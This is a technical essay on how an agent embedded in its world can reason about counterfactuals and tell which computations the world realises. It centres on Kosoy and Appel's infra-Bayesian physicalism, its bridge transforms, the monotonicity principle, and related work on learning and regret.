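| Fixed as XOR | {XOR}, all four rows realised | {XOR}, all four rows realised |

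The histories are the same as before, but the gate and the recording no longer differ. Even the row (0,0) counts as realised, although the device never uses it.

Ordinary probabilities don't solve this problem. Suppose the reasoner gives each gate a probability of 1/16. If s replaces every gate with one particular gate, Condition 2 requires the total weight on sets α that contain that gate to be at most 1/16. Over all sixteen gates, these totals add up to at most 1. But the sum includes the weight of each α once for every gate in it, so if the weights themselves add up to 1, no α can contain more than one gate. Every row is then realised in both worlds.

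Kosoy accepts this consequence. On a Bayesian hypothesis, which uses a single probability distribution, the transform implies that more or less all programs, including 2 + 2, are always running. The "more or less" may allow for contributions with a total weight below 1. In the list world, a contribution that puts a weight of 1/16 on the set of all sixteen gates still passes.

This is less strange if the reasoner is part of the universe it describes. A reasoner that knows the XOR table has presumably worked it out or read it somewhere, so the table is fixed by something in the universe, the state of the reasoner's own brain or memory. Kosoy and Appel suggest that physical facts of this kind may make realisation more objective than it first seems. A later version of the theory doesn't allow a hypothesis to assign high confidence to 7 × 9 being 63 unless something in the universe computes 7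 × 9.

But this defence doesn't help with a question about a particular region. Knowing the XOR table doesn't turn a list across the room into an XOR gate. To ask about the list, the reasoner has to set aside what it knows about XOR.

The theory allows for this. Kosoy told Filan that the formalism is *updateless*, meaning the agent chooses in advance how it will respond to everything it might observe, and judges those responses by its original beliefs. Its initial uncertainty about a computation therefore still matters after it has finished the calculation. This is an advantage over conditioning on the prices of a logical inductor, but it also makes the answer depend on which results the agent was originally uncertain about.

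### Overlapping outcomes

A program can also be partly realised. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1 and a lamp shows green or red. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0 and with probability 0.2 if it returns 1.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the reasoner has complete Knightian uncertainty about the result, the highest probability that the program is *not* realised is 1 minus this distance, or 0.3.

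We can check this with condition 2. If the program is not realised, α is {0, 1}, and the weight on each colour must be possible whichever result is correct. Green can therefore have a weight of at most 0.2 and red at most 0.1, so their total is at most 0.3. A lamp would behave like this if it showed the program's result 70% of the time (green for 0, red for 1) and ignored the program the other 30% of the time, when it was green two times out of three.

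The figure is an upper limit because other mechanisms could produce the same probabilities. For example, the lamp might depend on the program's result every time, with the result determining which of two biased coins is used. In a deterministic world where the program's result fixes the whole history, the limit is 1 if the two results lead to the same history and 0 if they lead to different ones.

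Now suppose the lamp always shows the result, but the reasoner doesn't know whether green means 0 or 1. The program is realised either way. But if the reasoner weights the two possibilities equally and combines them into one belief before applying the transform, then under that belief the lamp may be green half the time whatever the result, so the program can count as unrealised. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by transforming each hypothesis separately and combining them afterwards. A reasoner that doesn't know how a device encodes its results should therefore treat each encoding as a separate hypothesis.

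### Finding the reasoner in its world

Kosoy and Appel designed the transform so that an agent could find itself in a hypothesis about the whole universe. The agent's source code, G, is a program that takes a history h of observations and actions and returns the next action. Γ includes the program G(h) for every h. An agent can refer to its own code by *quining*, a standard technique for writing a program that has access to its own text.

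Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares what the universe would be like if G, given a red room as input, raised its left hand with what the universe would be like if G raised its right. If the two differ, the universe runs G on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Hutter needed a second program to extract an observer's experience from the record of a universe. Here the agent's own code and the belief about how the universe depends on that code replace the second program.

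This method doesn't count copies of the agent. Under the theory, the universe either runs G on a given input or does not, perhaps with some probability. Filan asked whether a universe with ten copies of the agent should get more weight than a universe with one, and Kosoy replied that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem to be two copies, but the count is less clear if they stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

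The agent chooses a policy by supposing that G acts as the policy prescribes and working out the expected loss. It supposes this only for histories in which the universe has also run G at every earlier step. Otherwise the agent would have to take responsibility for simulations of itself that start with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn from it.

We cannot tell from the set α where the universe runs G. We could try to find out by including only the states of one region in Φ, but the scribe, who copies results without calculating them, is again a problem. If a scribe copies the history of the one-bit device, the notes leave the same two gates open and realise the same three rows, provided that the reasoner believes the notes would have been different if the gate had been different. Only a recording that would have stayed the same if the gate had been different,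 like the one in the list world, fails the test.

### Why no computation can be ruled out

The table for the gate world gave only the largest α for each history. If an α passes, so does any subset of it that still contains the actual results, because condition 2 then has fewer cases to check. For the history 0, 1, 1, 0, the sets {XOR}, {NAND} and {XOR, NAND} all pass. The reasoner can be sure that the row (1,1) is realised, but it can never be sure that (0,0) is unrealised.

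Kosoy and Appel's reason for this is that any description of a physical state might leave out details. Kosoy told Filan, for example, that for all we know, something below the level of quantum fields encodes lots of suffering humans. Suppose the device's world also contains a tiny cell that we overlooked, which holds the result of the row (0,0). If we include the cell in the description, the physical state allows only {XOR} when the cell holds 0 and only {NAND} when it holds 1. Kosoy and Appel want a more detailed description to narrow down the possibilities without adding new ones, so the original description must already have allowed {XOR} and {NAND}.

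In the quantum version, the highest probability that the universe runs the agent on any given history is always 1, for the same reason. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore studies the highest probability that the universe does not run the agent on that history, which can vary. The two probabilities usually add up to more than 1, which is possible because both are upper limits.

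This limits what an agent can care about. Consider the history 0, 1, 1, 0 and two agents that prepare for the worst case.

| The agent loses 1 point if | Gate world | List world |
|---|---|---|
| The row (1,1) is not realised | 0 | 1 |
| The row (0,0) is realised | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants (1,1) to be realised has a reason to prefer the gate world, but one that wants (0,0) not to be realised expects the worst outcome in both worlds, so it has no reason to prefer either.

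The original theory generally works only for agents for which realising more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. It implies that the destruction of everything an agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and that adding another world, cut off from this one, can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants are. Most people would disagree, and Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

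Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. Humans may not reason as perfect physicalists, the formalism may contain a mistake, or we should accept the principle and its odd consequences. They also suggested that people who seem to prefer death to a terrible life may be unsure that death is the end. None of these is very satisfying for someone who wants to describe human preferences, since wanting a program not to run seems coherent.

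### The conservative transform

Kosoy later devised another version, the *conservative bridge transform*, which removes the monotonicity principle. It modifies the output of the original transform as follows.

1. Keep only the contributions that are maximal, which roughly means that we can't enlarge the sets α in them any further.
2. For each of these, vary the results of programs within α, as in condition 2, and add the contributions that this produces.
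3. Add whatever else a belief needs under the general definition, such as mixtures and contributions with less weight.

A program now runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the history 0, 1, 1, 0, the gate world leaves only {XOR, NAND}, so the row (0,0) is definitely not realised. The list world leaves only the set of all sixteen gates. An agent that wants (0,0) not to be realised can now succeed in both worlds.

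The new transform lacks a property of the original. An example shows this with a single program, whose result is either 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state.

| Belief about the result | Original transform allows | Conservative transform allows |
|---|---|---|
| It could be 1 or 2 | {1}, {2} and {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| It is 1 | {1} | {1} |

Under the original transform, ruling out a possibility in the input never adds a possibility to the output. The conservative transform breaks this rule. While the reasoner thinks the result could be 1 or 2, it is certain that nothing physical depends on the result. Once it learns that the result is 1, it becomes certain that the physical state fixes the result, even though it has learned only a mathematical fact and the physical state is the same.

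The same thing happens in the list world. A reasoner that uses the conservative transform is certain that no row is realised until it learns that the truth table is XOR, and then it becomes certain that all four are. A reasoner that uses the original transform at least allows from the start that all four might be realised.

Adding the hidden cell to the description also reverses a conclusion. Without the cell, the conservative transform rules out that (0,0) is realised, but with it, (0,0) is realised. This seems less serious, because people often conclude that something is absent and then find it when they look more closely. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects a real limit on learning, which is that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

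### Where the dependence comes from

Both transforms start from a belief about how the physical world depends on the results of programs. We wrote the belief for the gate world by running the device with each of the sixteen gates, and the belief for the list world by assuming that the history stays the same. The transform then distinguished the two worlds, but their histories are identical, so the difference came entirely from the beliefs we had written. This suggests that the method takes counterfactual support as an input rather than providing it.

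The problem is clearer if the world could depend on more than one gate. Let Γ contain the results of two programs, one called XOR and the other NAND, with four rows each. There are now 2⁸ = 256 computational universes, including ones in which the programs have the wrong truth tables. Suppose that the device uses the results of XOR. The history 0, 1, 1, 0 then leaves 32 universes open and realises three rows of XOR and none of NAND. If the device uses NAND instead, the same history also leaves 32 universes open, but all three realised rows belong to NAND. We can't determine from the transform which program the device uses, because the belief has to specify that.

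Writing the hypotheses as programs doesn't remove the difficulty. In Kosoy's sketch of a way to assign weights to hypotheses, each hypothesis is a program that can look up the results of other programs. A hypothesis about the one-bit device could look up each result of XOR, and the history would then depend on XOR. But another hypothesis could include code that works out the XOR directly. Its history would be the same whichever computational universe we supposed, so no row would be realised. Whether the world runs XOR would therefore depend on whether the program calls the function or contains its code, a choice that a programmer would regard as a matter of style.

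Filan asked Kosoy whether the link between physics and computation arises automatically or someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy replied that nobody has to specify it. The agent starts with a very broad set of hypotheses, like Solomonoff's, which includes many possible links between physics and computation and the possibility that there is no link. It then uses evidence to narrow them down.

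Evidence can help here. Suppose a screen shows 20 bits, and the reasoner suspects they are the answers to 20 hard yes-or-no questions in mathematics. The reasoner later works out the answers and finds that all 20 match. If the screen were unrelated to the questions and every pattern were equally likely, the chance of all 20 matching would be about one in a million. A hypothesis that stores the 20 bits as a list would also fit, but it needs about 20 more bits of code, so a Solomonoff-style reasoner gives it about a millionth of the weight. Each further match strengthens the case that the screen depends on the answers.

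For this test, the reasoner only has to compare its calculation with the bits on the screen. Both are part of the actual history, so the test doesn't require putting the world into a state it never enters. An embedded reasoner can therefore sometimes check the dependence from inside its world, even though the dependence is an input.

Kosoy could also reject the objection's assumption that a history is a complete hypothesis about a world. Kosoy has since renamed the theory *formal computational realism*, partly because the theory implies that a physical theory has no meaning until we combine it with beliefs about computations. On this view, the gate world and the list world are different hypotheses, so they can imply different things. Someone who believes that code is part of a hypothesis could say the same about the XOR and list programs. But a belief about dependence is easier to defend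 than a belief about code, because it doesn't require us to choose variables or decide what an edit to the program means.

This reply explains how a reasoner could have grounds for thinking that a region depends on a computation, but it covers only the results the region uses. A reasoner can compare its own calculations with the device's outputs for the rows (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). For (0,0), it can calculate that XOR gives 0 and NAND gives 1, but the device never produces a bit to compare these with. If the reasoner believes that the device uses XOR and not NAND, its only grounds are the weights it gave these hypotheses at the start. If it leaves the truth table open, the transform returns {XOR, NAND}, which correctly represents what the history fixes but doesn't determine what the device would have done with both bits at 0.

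## Which counterfactuals a reasoner inside the world can use

A reasoner inside a world can check whether a device depends on XOR only for the rows that the device uses. For the row (0,0), it needs one of the four sources of counterfactuals: the law, an intervention on the world program, a logical supposition, or uncertainty about computations. Unlike someone who studies the world from outside, an embedded reasoner is smaller than the world, does not know its location in the world, and may find out what it is going to do. The table compares how well the four sources work under these limits.

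| Test | Law run from another state | Intervention on the program | Logical supposition | Uncertainty about computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it need besides the history? | Which function is the law, and what can vary | The code, its variables and rules for editing them | What else changes with the result | How physics depends on programs |
| Can the reasoner avoid running the whole world? | Often, for a small region and a short time | Sometimes | If it finds a short proof | Perhaps, by leaving the rest open |
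| Must it know where it is? | Yes, to ask about itself | Yes, to ask about itself | Not if it uses proofs | No, but it needs its own code |
| Does it get an answer for (0,0)? | Yes | Yes | No, because the run never uses that row | Only if the hypothesis already settles it |
| Does it still work once the reasoner knows what it will do? | Yes | Yes | Only with a graph of what depends on what | Only if the reasoner keeps its original beliefs |

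None of the four works from the history alone, so a reasoner has to choose between them on the other tests.

### Running part of the world

A reasoner can often apply a law to a small region. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so its state t steps from now depends on a square of (2t + 1)² cells. That is 441 cells for 10 steps and about 4 million for 1,000. A reasoner could work out what a nearby gate would output if both its inputs were 0 without knowing about distant parts of the world. But it couldn't work out all the consequences of making a different choice, because the effects keep spreading.

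After an intervention, the reasoner has to rerun the program, except for the parts that the intervention doesn't affect. Icard's result about direct causes implies that no algorithm can always recognise those parts.

A proof can be much shorter than the run it describes. For example, we can prove that an XOR device that receives only 0s never changes, however long it runs. But a short proof may not exist for the question the reasoner cares about.

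With Knightian uncertainty, the reasoner doesn't have to describe the regions it knows nothing about. It may still have to do a lot of calculation, since the bridge transform considers every function from the set of computational universes to itself. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel leave for later work the question of how much computation the transform requires.

### Finding the place to intervene

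Suppose a reasoner runs an algorithm G and wants to know what would happen if G gave a different output. It plans to edit the world program where the output appears, but this plan is circular.

1. The program has variables for cells, and none of them has the label "output of G". To find the right cells, the reasoner needs an implementation map.
2. A map is correct only if the cells would also behave like G in other states.
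3. To find out what the cells would do in other states, the reasoner has to put them into those states.
4. To know which settings of the cells count as which states of G, it needs the map it was looking for in step 1.

A reasoner who can already intervene on single cells can break the circle by guessing a map, testing it and trying another if it fails. But the number of possible guesses grows quickly. A world of 1,000 cells has 499,500 pairs, and there are 14 useful ways to read the four settings of each pair as 0s and 1s, which makes about 7 million candidates. If the bit is spread over ten cells, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups and about 10³⁰⁸ ways to read each. The reasoner would also have to rerun part of the world for every test and know what the cells do in states they never enter.

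Other approaches start with a *bridge rule*, which specifies how the physical state translates into the agent's observations and how the agent's actions translate back into physics. Kosoy and Appel object that a bridge rule for a robot is about as long as one for a random clump of dust, so the agent starts out thinking it about equally likely to be either. This arguably matters less for a Solomonoff-style predictor, which makes only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes because of a thousand-bit rule, but practical learners can do much worse. If an agent has to guess a password, for example, each extra digit adds only about 3.3 bits to the description but multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten.

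Bridge rules also make some strange hypotheses too easy to state. One example is "If every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of physics change", although, as Kosoy and Appel point out, throwing a towel on the camera should not change the laws of physics. This hypothesis is short when stated in terms of the agent's observations, but it would be very long in terms of particles, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics.

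Their agent needs no bridge rule, because it looks for the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's code. This avoids the circularity in the steps above, but only because each hypothesis already includes an assumption about how the physical world depends on G. A reasoner without such an assumption can't use the method to find itself.

### What the history can settle

Evidence and a preference for short programs can settle some of these questions. Suppose the one-bit device runs for much longer than three steps but never uses the row (0,0). A list program and a gate program both need the inputs. Beyond those, the list program grows by about one bit per step, while the gate program stays the same length. If the gate program starts out 20 bits longer, the odds change as follows. The last column assumes that XOR is one bit shorter than NAND.

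| Steps | Gate against list | XOR against NAND |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | Even | 2 to 1 |
| 30 | 1,024 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 100 | About 10²⁴ to 1 | 2 to 1 |

After 30 steps, the gate takes 10 fewer bits than the list, so the odds in its favour are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1.

This is consistent with the rule that observations never change the relative weights of two programs that print the same thing. Before the run, the reasoner doesn't know which list to consider. There are 2³⁰ possible lists for 30 steps, and each new value of s rules out half of those that are left. The list that remains at the end had a tiny weight from the start.

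XOR and NAND give different outputs only on (0,0), so the odds between them stay at the prior value until that input occurs. A single occurrence rules out one of them. If the inputs are random, this usually happens quickly. Of the roughly 1.07 billion possible sequences of 30 inputs, only 1,346,269 avoid (0,0), or about 1 in 800.

A larger algorithm can have more rows than a run can use. A run of 30 steps can use at most 30 of the 1,024 rows of a ten-bit function. The reasoner can still have a justified opinion about the rest if its prior connects them to the rows it has seen. After a calculator has got a thousand sums right, a program that adds is a much shorter explanation than one that adds in those thousand cases and does something else in the others. This is the same induction that leads us to expect the next sum to be right, except that nobody will ever see whether a prediction about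 an unused row was correct.

### Learning from other devices

A reasoner can do better if the world contains another device of the same kind. Suppose a second device receives the input (0,0) and outputs 0. A world program can use one XOR gate for both devices, or NAND for the first and XOR for the second. If the extra gate and the instructions for when to use it take 12 more bits, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that the first device is also an XOR gate. Engineers rely on the same reasoning when they test a few chips from a batch.

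The reasoner needs grounds for treating the devices as the same kind of thing, so it could look inside them. Suppose it finds that the one-bit device consists of four identical small gates, wired like the XOR circuit made of four NAND gates, with the same intermediate values n, p and q.

During the run, the small gates receive only the inputs (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). NAND and XOR give the same outputs on these inputs, and the gates' outputs match them, so the gates could be either NAND or XOR. The table shows what the whole device would do if s and the input were both 0.

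| The small gates are | n | p | q | New s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new value of s is 0 in both cases, so the reasoner can conclude that the whole device computes XOR, although neither the device nor any of its parts ever receives (0,0).

This conclusion requires more than the history of the wires. The reasoner also has to assume that the four gates are the same, that they work the same way at every step, and that the wires carry the values from one gate to the next. These assumptions are about a law that covers several places and times, but they are easier to support than a direct guess about (0,0) because other parts of the world can provide evidence for or against them.

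### Experiments on oneself

An engineer can reset a gate, give it an input and write down the result. A reasoner can do this with a device across the room, and even with parts of itself, as people do when they test their own eyesight, but it can't do this with its whole self. To see how it would respond in another state, it would have to be in that state, with that state's memories and no memory of the experiment. If it remembered the experiment, it would be testing a different state. Somebody else could reset it and record what happens, but that experimenter would be outside the system.

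A reasoner can run its own code on hypothetical inputs. If it has the text of G, it can compute any row of G's table, including rows for histories that never happened, as long as the computation is small enough.

However, the calculation shows only what G returns, which may differ from what the reasoner's body would do. A machine that is supposed to run G might have a faulty circuit that matters only for one unusual input. The reasoner can compare G's results with its own past actions, and a long series of matches is good evidence that it runs G, but those matches can't reveal a fault in a circuit it has never used.

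According to Kosoy and Appel, an agent in infra-Bayesian physicalism that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulations, because the universe then runs G on those inputs. With the one-bit device, for example, if someone works out on paper that the XOR of 0 and 0 is 0, the notes fix the result of that row, so the row is now realised even though the device still hasn't used it. Kosoy and Appel therefore have to assume that the other programs an agent can run are not entangled with its own choices when they show that their theory agrees with ordinary decision theory for an agent that has a computer.

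The reasoner's present situation is the one input for which running the code is not hypothetical. If the reasoner calculates what G returns for that input, it has worked out what it is about to do.

### Knowing the answer and still asking

The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that for an agent that models itself well enough, predicting its action amounts to making the decision. In the discussion, one participant claims that an agent that knows exactly what it will do cannot use counterfactuals. Another replies that someone who knows which move a chess program will make can still ask what would happen if it made a different one. The first participant answers that if you knew everything that follows from the program's code, supposing a different move would make your beliefs inconsistent, and you could then prove anything. On this view, counterfactuals need some uncertainty,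 or at least a limit on how many deductions the reasoner makes.

The chess example is convincing because the rules of chess determine the position that results from any legal move. We can put the knight on another square and continue the game from there, whatever the program's code returns. This is an intervention on the board, and knowing the program's real move doesn't interfere with it.

Suppose the program is playing two games at once and has reached the same position in both. Changing the move on one board leaves the other game the same, but supposing that the program returned a different move changes both games. The second supposition is a logical counterfactual, and it is the one that leads to contradictions for someone who has worked out the program's answer. So the two participants may both be right, but about different questions.

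An agent's uncertainty matters most if the agent evaluates actions by conditioning on them. Meulemans and colleagues require their agents to have a "grain of uncertainty", meaning they give nonzero probability to every action after every possible history. Otherwise, the expected result of an action could be undefined. They note that the condition holds if the agent gives some weight to a universe in which everything happens at random.

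This makes the probabilities defined, but the answers may come from the random universe. Take the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma again, where defecting is worth 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one in a million to a universe where both choices are coin flips, and is otherwise sure that it and its copy will both cooperate.

- If it conditions on cooperating, it expects very slightly less than 2.
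- If it conditions on defecting, only the random universe is left. The copy then cooperates half the time, so the agent expects exactly 2.

The agent prefers to defect. If we add a universe where both copies defect, with a weight of one in 100,000, the expected value of defecting drops to about 1.05 and the agent cooperates. Its choice depends on tiny weights for universes it is almost certain it does not live in. Meulemans and colleagues have a reason to expect helpful weights, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. But this is a fact about the prior, and the agent's observations may never test it.

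The main alternative that Meulemans and colleagues discuss is to intervene on the action. The agent then updates its beliefs about universes only on what it perceives, so its action doesn't change the universes' weights. But the agent needs to know what would follow from defecting in a universe where it never defects, and this can't be determined if a deterministic universe is described only by its history.

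The philosopher Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent that chooses differently, instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood as in functional decision theory. Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no contradiction, even if the real agent knows what it will do. As with the proposal to let the source code vary with the policy, we would still need to decide what else is different in that case, including whether the agent's copies are also of the other kind.

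Knowing what they will do also doesn't seem to stop people from deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) observes that philosophers tend to focus on unhappy cases, such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts he won't write a review although he has strong reason to. Hieronymi considers happy cases, where people predict they will do what they have strong reason to do. For example, someone may be sure they will accept a job because the alternatives are worse. They have to compare the alternatives to make this prediction, so it would be odd if the prediction made the comparison meaningless.

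An agent can also keep the uncertainty it had at the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how infra-Bayesian agents do this. Each distribution in the agent's belief has a scale factor and an extra number, the *offset*. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds their value to the offset instead of forgetting it.

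Suppose a fair coin decides between two branches, and a policy earns 4 after heads and 10 after tails, so its expected value is 7. If the coin lands heads, an ordinary Bayesian agent now expects 4. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the heads branch at its original weight of 1/2 and records an offset of 1/2 × 10 = 5, so the total is still 1/2 × 4 + 5 = 7. The agent therefore continues to judge policies as it did before the coin landed. It then rescales its beliefs, but this doesn't change which policy it prefers. Because the offset is a single number, no one can recover from it what would have happened after tails.

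### What an embedded reasoner can learn

An agent might not need the right counterfactuals at the start if it could learn them. Learning theorists usually measure success by *regret*, the difference between an agent's loss and the loss of the best policy. A set of environments is learnable if some way of acting makes regret shrink towards zero in all of them.

Some sets of environments are not learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to Heaven, where the agent loses nothing from then on, and any other move leads to Hell, where it always loses as much as possible. The other environment reverses these results. If the agent makes the move with probability p, its long-run regret is 1 − p in one environment and p in the other, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them. More experience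 doesn't help, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after its first move, which it can't undo. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do about such traps.

Meulemans and colleagues show that if an agent gives some initial weight to the true universe, a universe that includes the agent, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. In this kind of Bayesian prediction, the total loss is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the truth. If w is 2^(−K), where K measures the universe's complexity, the bound is proportional to K, so the agent learns simple universes quickly.

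This guarantee covers only the history that happens, so the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents reach an equilibrium that allows for such errors, since each agent only has to respond well to its subjective beliefs. The researchers need additional conditions to show that agents approach an equilibrium based on how similar the agents really are.

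An agent smaller than its world usually can't give weight to the exact truth. Infra-Bayesian learning theory is an attempt to do without the assumption that it can. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends a general theory of regret bounds to hypotheses with Knightian uncertainty, though its bounds are slightly looser than the original theory's. The algorithm behind its upper bound forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then acts on them.

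Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, a proof of concept for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and another that visibly contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The learner chose the better option, taking only the closed box. But its programmers gave it a model of the kind of problem it faced, so it didn't have to find itself or the predictor in a description of the world.

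Infra-Bayesian physicalism still has no regret bounds. Kosoy and Appel expected that an agent should be able to achieve low regret if an experiment that adds little loss would reveal the true hypothesis, but they left the proof for later. They needed such results partly to justify their definition of counterfactuals, which they called tentative. At the time, the only result supporting the definition was that a policy's evaluation doesn't depend on what the policy would do after histories it could never produce. Removing the monotonicity principle did not provide the missing regret bounds.

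Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning that avoids experiments on the physical world. Because of traps, an agent can't in general learn about physics safely, but with enough computing power it can learn about mathematics. The agent first runs many calculations on a simulator, without observing the world, and then writes a program that will control its actions. The definition ignores the side effects of the calculations, since an agent that had to consider every simulation of itself could not experiment freely. The agent must also choose some of its calculations at random, so that no hypothesis can make an exception for exactly the cases the agent tests. The definition proposes what a theorem should say, but nobody has proved the theorem yet.

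Even with such a theorem, regret would depend on counterfactuals, because to calculate it we have to know how much the agent would have lost if it had followed a better policy. In a world with a single history, the agent follows one policy and suffers one loss. The losses of all the other policies have to come from the hypothesis, as does the output of the one-bit device for (0,0).
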